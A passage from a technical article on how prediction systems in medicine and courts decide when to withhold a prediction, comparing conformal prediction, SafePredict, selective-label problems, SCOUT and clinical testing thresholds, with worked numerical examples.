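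*Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the binomial bound with a program that predicts whether a drug trial will succeed. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Trial phase | Accuracy on all trials | Coverage | Accuracy on answered trials | Implied accuracy on refused trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
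| I | 54.9% | 78.7% | 68.9% | 3% |
| II | 60.0% | 54.1% | 70.0% | 48% |
| III | 71.9% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 49% |

In phases II and III, the withheld predictions were no more accurate than coin tosses, as one would hope. The phase I figures are hard to believe, because if the withheld predictions were right only 3% of the time, reversing them would make them right 97% of the time. The two accuracy figures for phase I probably don't describe the same predictions. Lu and colleagues say in their methods that they set the threshold on a calibration set, but in their results that they set it on the training set. If they used the training set, the bound would not hold, because programs do better on the cases they have learned from.

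### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that if the user chooses an error probability ε, the set contains the true label with probability 1 − ε. The method works with almost any base predictor.

To build the set, the system tries each label in turn. Suppose a clinic has 999 past moles with known diagnoses, and a new mole arrives. The system provisionally labels it "benign" and calculates how unusual it would be among the benign and malignant moles on file. If 20 of the 1,000 moles, counting the new one, are at least as unusual, the label "benign" gets a p-value of 0.02. If ε is 0.05, the system drops the label because its p-value is below ε. The system then tries "malignant". If 300 moles are at least as unusual, the p-value is 0.30 and the label stays. The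 set is therefore {malignant}.

*Classification with Reject Option* turns prediction sets into a refusal rule for yes-or-no questions. The system answers only when the set holds exactly one label. A set with both labels means the system can't separate them, as with a borderline mole. An empty set means neither label fits, which suggests a mole unlike those on file. The two kinds of refusal might call for different follow-up, but a plain confidence threshold doesn't distinguish between them.

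In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true label. "Hit rate" is a safer name, because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of cases answered. With a hit rate of 95%, more than 5% of the answers can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients get 600 one-label sets and 400 two-label sets. The two-label sets contain every possible answer, so all 50 misses fall among the 600 patients who get an answer, and the error rate for those patients is 50/600, or 8.3%.

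If a share s of all sets contain one label and a share e are empty, the error rate among answered cases is (ε − e)/s. For a given ε, empty sets lower this rate because each one counts as a miss without giving anyone a wrong answer. Krstajic (2020), in *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, lists four ways to reach a hit rate of 86%. The coverage and error rates in the table follow from his figures.

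| Two-label sets | Empty sets | Correct one-label sets | Wrong one-label sets | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | nothing to count |
| 50% | 4% | 36% | 10% | 46% | 21.7% |
| 15% | 12% | 71% | 2% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 86% | 14% | 100% | 14.0% |

Researchers disagree about whether conformal prediction is suitable for refusing cases. Mehrtens and colleagues object to published work in pathology that keeps only one-label sets to raise accuracy, because conformal prediction doesn't control the accuracy of those sets. They recommend a calibrated threshold instead. *Classification with Reject Option* proves an error rate for one-label sets and argues that earlier papers used incorrect formulas. The two positions are compatible, because the hospital can calculate the error rate once it knows how many sets hold one label, but doesn't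 choose that rate directly. To lower it from 8.3% to 5%, the hospital would have to reduce ε, which also produces more two-label sets. For example, if ε = 2.5% left 500 one-label sets, the error rate would be 25/500, or 5%. A fixed calibration set also introduces some sampling error, and *Classification with Reject Option* adds an allowance for it like the one in the binomial method.

Conformal sets seem more useful when there are many possible labels. A dermatologist might be glad to know that a lesion is one of two conditions rather than any of seven. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule for this situation, in which the user chooses a maximum set size and the system refuses any case whose set is larger. But treatment often depends on a single distinction. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained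 both, so they didn't help in deciding what to do.

### Conjugate prediction

Conjugate prediction is the 2016 method that Kocak and colleagues developed before SafePredict. It borrows from conformal prediction but ends up with a threshold on the base predictor's score. The method raises the threshold until the calibration cases satisfy

(E + 1)/(A + 1) < ε · (1 + 1/E₀)/(1 + 1/N),

where N is the size of the calibration set and E₀ is the number of errors in it before any refusals. The added ones are small corrections for the fact that the next case is not in the calibration set.

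With 1,000 calibration cases, 100 errors among them and a target of 5%, the right side is about 5.04%. A threshold that answers 800 cases passes with up to 39 errors, compared with 24 under Geifman and El-Yaniv's search. The hospital can therefore answer more patients, but it has almost no safety margin, because a threshold that just passes, with an error rate of 4.9% among the answered calibration cases, could easily have a true error rate above 5%.

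In the test on handwritten digits, conjugate prediction refused 9.1% of cases and had an error rate of 0.87%, against a target of 1%. Chow's rule with corrected probabilities did much worse, refusing 33.3% and 96.2%. However, the result for conjugate prediction comes from a single run with a calibration set of nearly 18,000 digits. A small margin is reasonable with so many labelled cases, but few clinics have nearly that many.

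### Brain tumours on MRI

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested a simple threshold rule for refusing medical images. She fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a model that takes both images and text, to sort MRI images into glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The system refused an image if the highest of the four label probabilities was below 0.6 or their entropy was above 1.0. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 when one label has all of it to about 1.39 when four labels share it equally.

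| | Before refusal | After refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Images answered | 1,000 | 982 |
| Correct | 966 | 960 |
| Wrong | 34 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 96.60% | 97.76% |
| 95% confidence interval for accuracy | 95.29% to 97.56% | 96.63% to 98.52% |

The system withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong and 6 were right. Eighteen images picked at random would have included fewer than one error on average, so the scores were clearly useful on these images. The two confidence intervals overlap, but they come from largely the same predictions, so the overlap is a poor test of whether refusal helped.

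It is less clear how much the rule helped. The system refused 18 cases, which included 12 of the 34 errors, and released the other 22 errors. If all 18 refusals had been errors, 16 would have remained, for an error rate of 1.63%. The actual rate was 2.24%, compared with 3.40% for random refusals. Alshamlan calculates that the rule achieved 65.5% of the possible reduction, with an interval from 41.9% to 87.8%.

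These results don't guarantee a set error rate. Alshamlan chose the two cut-offs by trial and has no record of which images she used, so she can't rule out that they included the test images, which would make the results too favourable. Even if she chose the cut-offs properly, the upper end of the interval for the error rate after refusal is 3.37%, barely below the 3.40% measured before refusal. A hospital that wanted a 3% limit at this level of confidence couldn't rely on these 1,000 images. The dataset also has no patient identifiers. If many of the images are slices from the same people, they carry less information than images from 1,000 separate patients would, and the true uncertainty is greater.

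Most of the errors confused one type of tumour with another. The model labelled only one of the 860 images with a tumour as tumour-free, and it raised no false alarms on the 140 tumour-free images. The missed tumour is probably the most dangerous of the 34 errors, but nobody can tell whether it was among the 12 that the system caught, because Alshamlan did not keep the individual predictions. Without them, she also cannot work out how other thresholds would have performed. She notes that one more run of the model, with no retraining, would produce a full curve of errors against coverage.

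A second program in the same study graded gliomas as high or low. It was right on 74.0% of its test samples, whereas answering "high" every time would have been right on 79.5%. Alshamlan didn't test refusal on this program, so the threshold's success on tumour types is no evidence that a similar threshold would work for grading.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What the user sets | What it assumes | What it promises |
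|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Cost of a refusal relative to an error | Known true probabilities | Lowest expected cost |
| Threshold with an upper bound | Target error rate and failure probability δ | Independent cases from one unchanging population | Error rate within the target, except with probability δ |
| Conformal prediction with one-label answers | Hit rate of the sets | Exchangeable cases | The hit rate over all sets, from which the error rate among answers follows |
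| Conjugate prediction | Target error rate | Independent cases from one unchanging population | Error rate within the target, with little margin |
| SafePredict | Target error rate | Nothing about where the cases come from | Expected error rate within the target in the long run |

The three methods that use past cases to set a cut-off give a hospital a guarantee that applies from the first new patient, which SafePredict can't offer. That guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the old ones. Chow's rule has the same problem in practice, because the hospital has to use past patients to estimate the rule's probabilities.

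*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the misses of conformal prediction are independent when cases are exchangeable and each label arrives before the next case. A long run of misses is then very unlikely, so it would suggest that the patient population has changed.

### A different hospital or scanner

Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction across hospitals with CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five medical centres. They trained networks to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three centres and calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 images from the same three. The sets reached the target hit rate on new images from these centres but fell short on images from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new centres restored the target hit rate without retraining the networks.

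A change in how common a disease is can cause a similar failure, even with the same scanner. When Mehrtens and colleagues resampled images from the original three centres to alter the proportion with tumours, the hit rate again missed its target. A confidence threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose that, among answered cases, a program is wrong on 2% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. If 10% of the answered patients are sick, the error rate is 3.8%, which meets a 5% target. At a specialist clinic where 30% of the answered patients are sick, it is 7.4%, even though the program has not changed.

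This second kind of change is easier to correct. If a hospital knows from its records how common each disease is, it can resample or reweight the old calibration cases to match, as Mehrtens and colleagues recommend. Neither helps with a new scanner, because its images look different from the old ones. The hospital then needs new labelled images, which Mehrtens and colleagues point out might be better used to improve the program itself.

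Another approach is to find a confidence score that still ranks cases well after a change. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. It implies that, among rules that refuse the same share of correct predictions, the rule that releases the fewest wrong ones ranks each case by how common such cases are among the program's correct predictions, divided by how common they are among its wrong ones. A network's highest output probability gives the same ranking if it equals the true chance of being right, but in modern networks it often doesn't.

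Heng and Soh therefore estimate the ratio from distances. They measure how close the network's internal representation of a new image is to those of training images it classified correctly and to those of training images it got wrong. An image from a new scanner that resembles past mistakes would get a low score, even if the network gave its label a probability of 99%. They also combine this score with one based on the network's outputs. They report that their scores consistently did better than existing ones on general image and language benchmarks where the appearance of the inputs changed but the possible labels did not.

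These benchmarks involve changes such as going from photographs to paintings, so how well the scores would work across scanners is uncertain. The distance method also needs enough training images that the network got wrong, and a very accurate network gets few wrong. Above all, the hospital can't work out where to put the threshold from a better ranking alone. If the new scanner makes every image harder to read, the old threshold may let through too many errors even if the ranking is still perfect.

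There is little evidence on how well these methods work when a system moves to a different hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues measured how often sets of possible diagnoses included the correct one, not the error rate among answered cases, and they studied one kind of tissue at five centres. Alshamlan took her training and test images from the same collection, so her results don't show how her system would perform on images from another hospital's scanner. For now, the best-supported remedy is to recalibrate on local cases, perhaps adding SafePredict to the threshold to catch later changes. Both require the hospital to find out the correct diagnoses for its own recent patients.

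## Finding out whether the predictions were right

Kocak and colleagues assume that SafePredict receives the label of every case, including refused ones, before the next case arrives. A hospital has to get that label through a biopsy or months of follow-up, and whether it does often depends on what the program predicted.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose a clinic sees 500 more patients in the time it takes to confirm one diagnosis. If a new scanner raises the program's error rate to 25%, SafePredict can't react until the clinic confirms the first diagnoses from that scanner. By then the program has misread about 125 scans, and if its earlier record was good, SafePredict has released nearly all of those wrong readings.

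The validity theorem assumes immediate labels, but a hospital can still use it when diagnoses are delayed. If every diagnosis arrives before another 100 patients have come in, the hospital can run 100 copies of SafePredict in rotation, so that each copy handles every hundredth patient and has its last label before its next case. The theorem then applies to each copy separately, and adding up the 100 bounds allows an excess over the target error rate 10 times (√100) as large as with immediate labels. For a 5% target and 10,000 expected answers, the allowed excess rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 16. Bringing it back to 1.6 would take a million answers.

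If labels go missing at random, as when a laboratory accidentally loses one result in five, SafePredict can skip those cases and update on the rest, which are still a fair sample. Skipping cases is much riskier when labels are missing for reasons related to the prediction.

### Patients nobody tests

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one mole photographed, and 100 of the moles are malignant. The program flags 150 moles, of which 80 are malignant, and clears the other 850, of which 20 are malignant. Doctors biopsy all the flagged moles but only 85 of the cleared ones, where they find 2 of the 20 cancers the program missed.

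| | Among the 235 biopsied patients | Among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 72 | 90 |
| Error rate | 31% | 9% |
| Share of cancers the program flagged | 98% | 80% |

The biopsy records make the program look less accurate overall, and better at finding cancer, than it really is. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Begg and Greenes with describing it in 1983. Machine learning researchers call labels that exist only because of an earlier decision *selective labels*.

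*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines another problem, which arises in programs that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors decide whom to test partly from information that isn't in the ECG. They may order a definitive test for a patient with a normal ECG only because something else looks alarming. Tested patients with normal ECGs can therefore have a high rate of disease, and a program that learns from tested patients may learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign, even though this pattern doesn't hold among untested patients.

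Sometimes no later test can show whether a prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody finds out whether that patient would have woken up. The study scores predictions in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise compares them with experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect.

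How selective labels would mislead SafePredict depends on which patients have them. In the example of 1,000 scans, the confidence threshold refused 200 cases, and the program was wrong on 70 of these and on 30 of the 800 it answered. If only the refused patients had follow-up tests, and the hospital gave all their labels to SafePredict, the program's error rate would appear to be 35%. SafePredict would soon refuse almost everyone, although the error rate on the 800 cases the program answered was 3.75%, within the 5% target.

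SafePredict's own refusals are a fairer source of labels because it chooses them at random. But it refuses very few cases when a program has a good record. If it answers 99.9% of cases, only one patient in a thousand provides a label this way. With η = 1 and a label for every patient, SafePredict needed about 35 of the new scanner's patients to return to even odds, but it would need several thousand if its only labels came from its refusals.

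Retraining on selective labels can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one of two kinds of case, and every accepted case turns out positive. The new data contain no negative cases, so retraining pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed. The amnesic variant of SafePredict rebuilds the base predictor from recent cases, so it would run the same risk in a clinic that tested only some of its patients.

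### Labels only after a refusal

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a system that receives a label only when it refuses. This describes a clinic where refused patients have a definitive test and answered patients go home. The system starts with N candidate rules, each of which gives either a diagnosis or a refusal for any patient. It keeps a list of the rules it has never caught in a mistake, and handles each patient as follows:

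1. If all the rules on the list agree, follow them.
2. Otherwise, toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability p.
3. On heads, refuse the case, obtain the label, and strike off every rule that would have given a wrong diagnosis.
4. On tails, give a diagnosis that at least one remaining rule supports.

The system uses the coin because if it answered whenever it could, it would never get the labels it needs to find its faulty rules. With the coin, a faulty rule is unlikely to cause much more than 1/p mistakes before the system removes it.

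Gangrade and colleagues compare the system with the rule that, in hindsight, makes no mistakes and refuses the fewest patients. Over T patients, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system makes at most 9N · ln(2N/δ)/p mistakes and refuses roughly pT more patients than that rule. With N = 10 rules, T = 100,000 patients, p = 10% and δ = 5%, this allows about 5,400 mistakes and 10,300 extra refusals. Halving p would double the limit on mistakes and roughly halve the extra refusals.

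In general, a system that makes about T^μ mistakes on T patients must also make about T^(1−μ) extra refusals. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 patients this could mean 100 mistakes and 100 extra refusals, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra refusals. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these exponents, even if all the patients come from one unchanging population.

The bound on mistakes rises quickly as the number of rules grows. With 600 rules, it would exceed the number of patients. A second version of the method, for an unchanging population, lowers the bound to about 16,500 expected mistakes in 100,000 patients, which is still too high for a hospital to rely on.

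Gangrade and colleagues used 600 rules in their experiments. In one test, the system classified the CIFAR-10 photographs and received the true label whenever it refused. In the other, it identified gases from 8 sensors, and whenever it refused, it received the prediction of a second model that used all 16. Every rule made mistakes in both tests, so Gangrade and colleagues eliminated a rule only after its mistakes exceeded a small allowance. The system then refused at most slightly more often than the rule with the fewest mistakes, and its excess mistakes stayed low. Their theory doesn't cover this relaxed version.

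A hospital would need the relaxed version. If two diseases sometimes look identical on a scan, any rule that never makes a mistake has to refuse all such patients, so the comparison is with a very cautious rule. The gas experiment also resembles medicine, because its labels were the outputs of a better model. Similarly, a hospital that treats a radiologist's reading as the label would count the program as wrong whenever the program is right and the radiologist is wrong.

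### Testing a patient or predicting

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) sets a target error rate explicitly. Its example is a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic that wants to isolate infected patients using as few tests as possible. For each patient, the hospital either pays for a test, which shows whether the patient is infected, or predicts "sick" or "healthy" from symptoms such as fever and blood oxygen.

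The safety condition uses a limit α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all patients so far who were classified wrongly must be at or below α after every patient, including the first. In this respect it is stricter than validity in SafePredict, which allows a high error rate at first.

The method, SCOUT, assumes a logistic model. Each patient has a score s, a weighted sum of the symptoms, and the probability of being sick is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If the hospital predicts the more likely answer without a test, its chance of error is 1/(1 + exp(|s|)), which is highest at s = 0, where it is 1/2, and falls as s moves away from 0 in either direction.

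The best policy is therefore to test every patient whose score lies between −τ and τ and predict for the rest. Each test costs the same and removes one patient's chance of error, so the hospital should test the patients whose predictions are most likely to be wrong. The best τ is the smallest one that keeps the average error at or below α. Baharav and colleagues prove that this rule needs the fewest tests if the limit has to hold only on average.

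In practice, a hospital doesn't know the weights in the score or how common each score is. SCOUT estimates the weights from half of the tested patients and the distribution of symptoms from every second patient, tested or not. To allow for mistakes in both estimates, it then aims for an error rate below α and widens the band of scores that lead to a test. As the estimates improve, the band narrows towards the ideal one.

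Baharav and colleagues prove that SCOUT satisfies the safety condition and that its number of unnecessary tests grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of patients. If it ordered 1,000 unnecessary tests for the first 10,000 patients, it would order a little over 10,000 for the first million, so the share of patients tested unnecessarily would fall from 10% to about 1%. The proof assumes that patients arrive independently from one unchanging population and that their symptom values are spread smoothly over the whole possible range.

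The simulations used an error limit, α, of 5% and then 10% with two symptoms, and 10% with eight. SCOUT's error rate began far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it. With the ideal threshold, which meets the limit only on average, the error rate often went over. The share of unnecessary tests fell over time, as expected from the theory. All the patients were synthetic and followed the logistic model.

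SCOUT depends heavily on that model, because its labels come from patients with middling scores while its predictions are for patients with extreme ones. It has to use the logistic curve to extrapolate from one group to the other. If an infection causes almost no symptoms in one age group, infected patients of that age get low scores, SCOUT classifies them as healthy, and they go home without a test that would reveal the error.

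### Errors among all patients or among answered patients

Baharav and colleagues divide errors by all patients, including tested patients, whose diagnoses count as correct. SafePredict and ExAUL, the threshold method of Lee and colleagues, divide by answered cases only. In the example of 1,000 scans, 30 errors in 800 answered cases is an error rate of 3.75%. If the other 200 patients get a test that is always right, the error rate among all patients is 3.0%.

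If the error rate across all patients is limited to α, the error rate among patients who get a prediction can be as high as α/(1 − share tested). The difference between the two rates grows with the share of patients tested.

| Share of patients tested | Error rate a 1% limit allows among the untested | Error rate a 5% limit allows among the untested |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
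| 80% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

The gap is especially wide for SCOUT. Baharav and colleagues scale their model so that scores lie between −1 and 1, so even the clearest patient has a 27% chance of a wrong prediction. To keep the error rate at 5% over all patients, the hospital can leave at most about 19% of them untested, and it would misclassify at least 27% of those. If the 5% limit applied only to untested patients, the hospital would have to test everyone. Diseases with more telling symptoms need a wider range of scores, which Baharav and colleagues leave to later work.

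A limit on errors as a share of all patients suits a health authority that wants to know how many people in total will be misclassified. The error rate among patients who received a prediction is the relevant one for a patient sent home without a test. A hospital can also meet the all-patients limit by testing more people, without making any of its predictions more reliable.

### Labels only after an answer

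Some systems receive the correct answer only for the cases they don't refuse. For example, a clinic that refers its refused patients to another hospital and never hears back can check only the predictions it released. Gangrade and colleagues note that earlier work by Cortes and colleagues made this assumption, and they consider both situations realistic.

ExAUL works under this restriction. The user reports whether each answer was right, but gives no report after a refusal. ExAUL has to choose among 1,000 thresholds, and trying them one at a time would be very slow, so Lee and colleagues have it work out what other thresholds would have done. Suppose the program's confidence is 0.8 and ExAUL has drawn a threshold of 0.6, so it releases the answer, which turns out to be wrong. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have released the same answer, so ExAUL can penalize all of them at once. If it had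 drawn 0.9 and refused, the refusal would have shown only that thresholds above 0.8 refuse this case.

ExAUL then scales up each penalty according to how unlikely it was to get that information, so that it doesn't judge rarely tried thresholds too leniently. With this sharing of information, the regret bound grows at the same rate as if ExAUL received the correct answer to every question. The bound would otherwise be larger by a factor of about 32 (√1,000).

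Two papers from 2026 reach a similarly encouraging result in a different setting. Ordinary cases come from an unchanging population, but an opponent can insert any number of strange ones among them. Every mistake counts against the system, as does every refusal of an ordinary case, but refusing a strange case does not. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) found a method with at most about T^(3/4) mistakes and T^(3/4) wrongful refusals. They also gave a version for *censored* feedback, where refusing a case hides its label, with nearly the same guarantee.

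Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced both mistakes and wrongful refusals to about √T over T cases, if the opponent chooses its strange cases in advance. Ignoring constants, that is 100 of each instead of 1,000 for 10,000 cases. More generally, allowing T^α mistakes gives T^(1−α) wrongful refusals, the same tradeoff that Gangrade and colleagues found when labels came only from refusals. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do better even with every label available, so hiding the labels of refused cases increases both numbers by at most a constant factor. When those labels are hidden, their method updates its list of possible rules only after a mistake.

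The main assumption behind these two results is that a fixed rule determines every label exactly. This assumption fails in medicine because two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses.

It also matters ethically whether labels come from the cases a system refuses or the ones it answers. A system that learns from refusals can get more information by ordering extra tests, whereas one that learns from answers has to release some predictions it would otherwise withhold, and patients bear the consequences. A clinic should usually be able to avoid this by following up the patients whose cases the system refused and comparing the withheld predictions with what their doctors found.

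### Random audits of answered cases

The most direct remedy for missing labels is to check a random sample of the answered cases. The hospital chooses an audit rate q, randomly selects that share of the patients, and gives them the definitive test. If q is 10%, it multiplies the number of errors in the sample by ten to estimate the total. In the mole example, the 2 cancers among the 85 biopsied patients would give an estimate of about 20, which is the true number. The hospital must pick the 85 at random, because if doctors chose the most suspicious of the cleared moles, multiplying by ten would overstate the misses.

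Audits can also supply SafePredict with labels. If the hospital samples answered and refused patients at the same rate, and updates the weight only on the sampled cases, the validity theorem applies to the sample. Because selection doesn't depend on anything about the patient, the result carries over to all patients, but the excess is 1/√q times as large, where q is the audit rate. At an audit rate of 10%, the 1.6-point excess in the earlier example becomes 5.0 points, and at 1% it becomes 16. The system also reacts more slowly, because at an audit rate of 10% the hospital needs about 350 patients from the new scanner to get 35 labels.

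If the system diagnoses 800 patients, auditing 10% of them means 80 extra tests and finds about 3 of the 30 errors. Those 3 patients get the right diagnosis, but most of the other 77 have a test they didn't need. If the test is a biopsy, some patients will have complications. A second reading by a radiologist is safer, but it is only another opinion, and both readers will miss a cancer that is invisible on the scan.

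A hospital can reduce the number of audits by auditing some groups of patients at higher rates than others, as long as it records each patient's chance of being audited. Suppose 100 of the 800 patients were just above the confidence threshold. Auditing 20% of these and 5% of the other 700 takes 55 tests instead of 80. Each error found in the first group then counts as 5 and each error found in the second as 20, so one or two unexpected errors among the confident predictions would change the estimate substantially. The hospital shouldn't lower the second rate to zero. SCOUT in effect uses a rate of zero for patients with extreme scores, and a small random audit of them would be the obvious way to test its logistic model.

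### Defendants nobody releases

Courts have selective labels too, because nobody can observe whether a defendant detained before trial would have returned to court. They can't fix this with an audit, which would mean releasing randomly chosen defendants whom a judge had decided to hold. When judges detain the people a program marks as risky, its false alarms go unnoticed, whereas a clinic that tests only flagged patients overlooks the diseases the program missed.

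Suppose a system releases predictions for 800 defendants. The judge frees 600 of them, and 30 of those predictions turn out wrong. The other 200 defendants stay in jail, so the predictions about them can't be checked. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.75%, if all 200 of those predictions were right, to 28.75%, if all were wrong, so nobody can tell from these records whether the system met a 5% target.

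The error rate would be exactly 5% if predictions about detained defendants were wrong as often as predictions about released ones. But judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, so the two groups probably differ even where their records match. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data can only narrow the range of possible answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming that release depends on nothing relevant outside the records and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

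Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while another releases 800 of 1,000. The program picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, which leaves 800 people whose conduct is on record. If fewer of them failed to return to court than of the stricter judge's 800, the program chose better than that judge at the same release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the approach on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

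More recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues develops statistical methods for such comparisons and applies them in a real criminal justice setting. In a commentary on that work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the main difficulty is that the data come from the same decision process the new system is supposed to improve.

Contraction compares failures among released defendants, so it doesn't give the error rate that a refusal method is meant to control. It also can't be used to evaluate a program that would release someone whom even the most lenient judge detained.

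## Refusal as a request for more patient data

When software refuses a case, a clinic can usually ask for more data, such as a retaken photograph, whereas a court can't find out what a detained defendant would have done. Collecting more data costs money, takes time and sometimes harms the patient, so the clinic needs a rule for when to ask for it. Medicine had such a rule long before it had software that refuses cases.

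### Two thresholds for testing

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, consider a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and act on the result. They derive two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The doctor should withhold treatment below the *testing threshold*, treat without testing above the *test-treatment threshold*, and test between the two.

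Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient, H the harm of treating a healthy one, and R the harm of the test itself, including its cost. If no test is available, treating is better than withholding whenever p is above H/(H + B). A test has a sensitivity Se, the share of sick patients who test positive, and a specificity Sp, the share of healthy patients who test negative. Testing everyone and treating those who test positive has an expected value of

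p · Se · B − (1 − p) · (1 − Sp) · H − R,

compared with 0 for withholding treatment and pB − (1 − p)H for treating at once. Setting the first expression equal to each of the other two gives

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) · H + R] / [(1 − Sp) · H + Se · B],

test-treatment threshold = [Sp · H − R] / [Sp · H + (1 − Se) · B].

Suppose treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one. Without a test, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. Now suppose there is a blood test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and which does a twentieth as much harm as unnecessary treatment. The doctor should then send home patients whose probability of disease is below 3.4%, treat those above 28.8% without testing, and test those in between.

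The patient at 40% doesn't need the test because it can't change the decision. A positive result would raise the probability to 73%, and a negative one would lower it to 14%, which is still above 10%. Chow's rule with κ = 0.1 would refuse this patient because the diagnosis is uncertain. Uncertainty may be a good reason to withhold a prediction, but it isn't enough to justify a blood test.

### Choosing a test and knowing when to stop

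If several tests are available, the doctor can calculate how much each one improves on the best decision without a test, then subtract its harm. Suppose the clinic also offers a biopsy with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, which does 40% as much harm as treating a healthy patient. The table gives the net gain from each test, where 1 is the harm of treating a healthy patient.

| Probability of disease | Net gain from the blood test | Net gain from the biopsy | Best choice |
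|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.10 | −0.28 | Withhold treatment |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.41 | Blood test |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.27 | Biopsy |
| 40% | −0.29 | −0.01 | Treat |

The more accurate test isn't always the better one to request. At a probability of 10%, the biopsy's extra accuracy doesn't make up for its extra harm. Even a perfect test would gain only 0.9 at this probability, so a test that did more harm than that would never be worth requesting. Delay can also change which test is better. If sick patients lost a tenth of the benefit of treatment while waiting for the biopsy result, the biopsy's net gain at 20% would fall from 0.27 to 0.10, and the blood test would be the better choice.

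This calculation requires reasonable estimates of p and of each test's accuracy. Algorithms that learn when to test, such as SCOUT, have to estimate these risks from the patients they are applied to.

A clinic should stop requesting data when no remaining test has a positive net gain. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, the doctor then treats or withholds treatment, whichever has the higher expected value. A prediction system with a target error rate may be unable to make an acceptable prediction at that point. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being sick, no tests are left, and treatment has the higher expected value. The doctor should treat, but a prediction of "sick" would be wrong 80% of the time and a prediction of "healthy" 20% of the time. Both error rates exceed a 5% target, so the system should refer the patient to a clinician, who can decide to treat without claiming to know the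 diagnosis.

### Repeating a test until the evidence is strong enough

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to keep testing when results arrive one at a time. His sequential test tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far if the patient is sick, divided by their probability if the patient is healthy. The user chooses a, the acceptable share of healthy patients called sick, and b, the acceptable share of sick patients called healthy. Testing continues until the ratio rises to (1 − b)/a or falls to b/(1 − a). The test calls the patient sick in the first case and healthy in the second.

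If a and b are both 5%, the two limits are 19 and 1/19. With the blood test above, each positive result multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each negative result divides it by 4. Two more positives than negatives give a ratio of 16, just short of 19, and three more give 64. The clinic therefore needs three more results of one kind than of the other, if repeated results are independent.

About half of all patients (52%) would get an answer after three tests, and the average would be 4.8 tests. Only 1.5% of answers would be wrong, because the odds of 64 to 1 are well above the required 19 to 1. If the clinic instead gave everyone seven tests and went with the majority, 3.3% would be wrong. Wald's rule makes fewer errors with fewer tests on average because it stops early when the results agree and uses more tests only when they conflict.

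The limits on a and b apply to healthy and sick patients separately, so they don't limit the share of "sick" answers that are wrong. If 1% of patients have the disease, three net positives raise the probability of disease to just 39%. The clinic would need six net positives to be 95% sure that a patient is sick.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that repeated results are independent. Suppose one patient in ten has a permanent condition that makes every result wrong, while each result for the other nine is right with a probability of 8/9. The test is still right 80% of the time overall, but three positives in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 6 instead of 64. Repeating the test would add very little for these patients, so the clinic should request a different test.

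### Why a second prediction needs its own threshold

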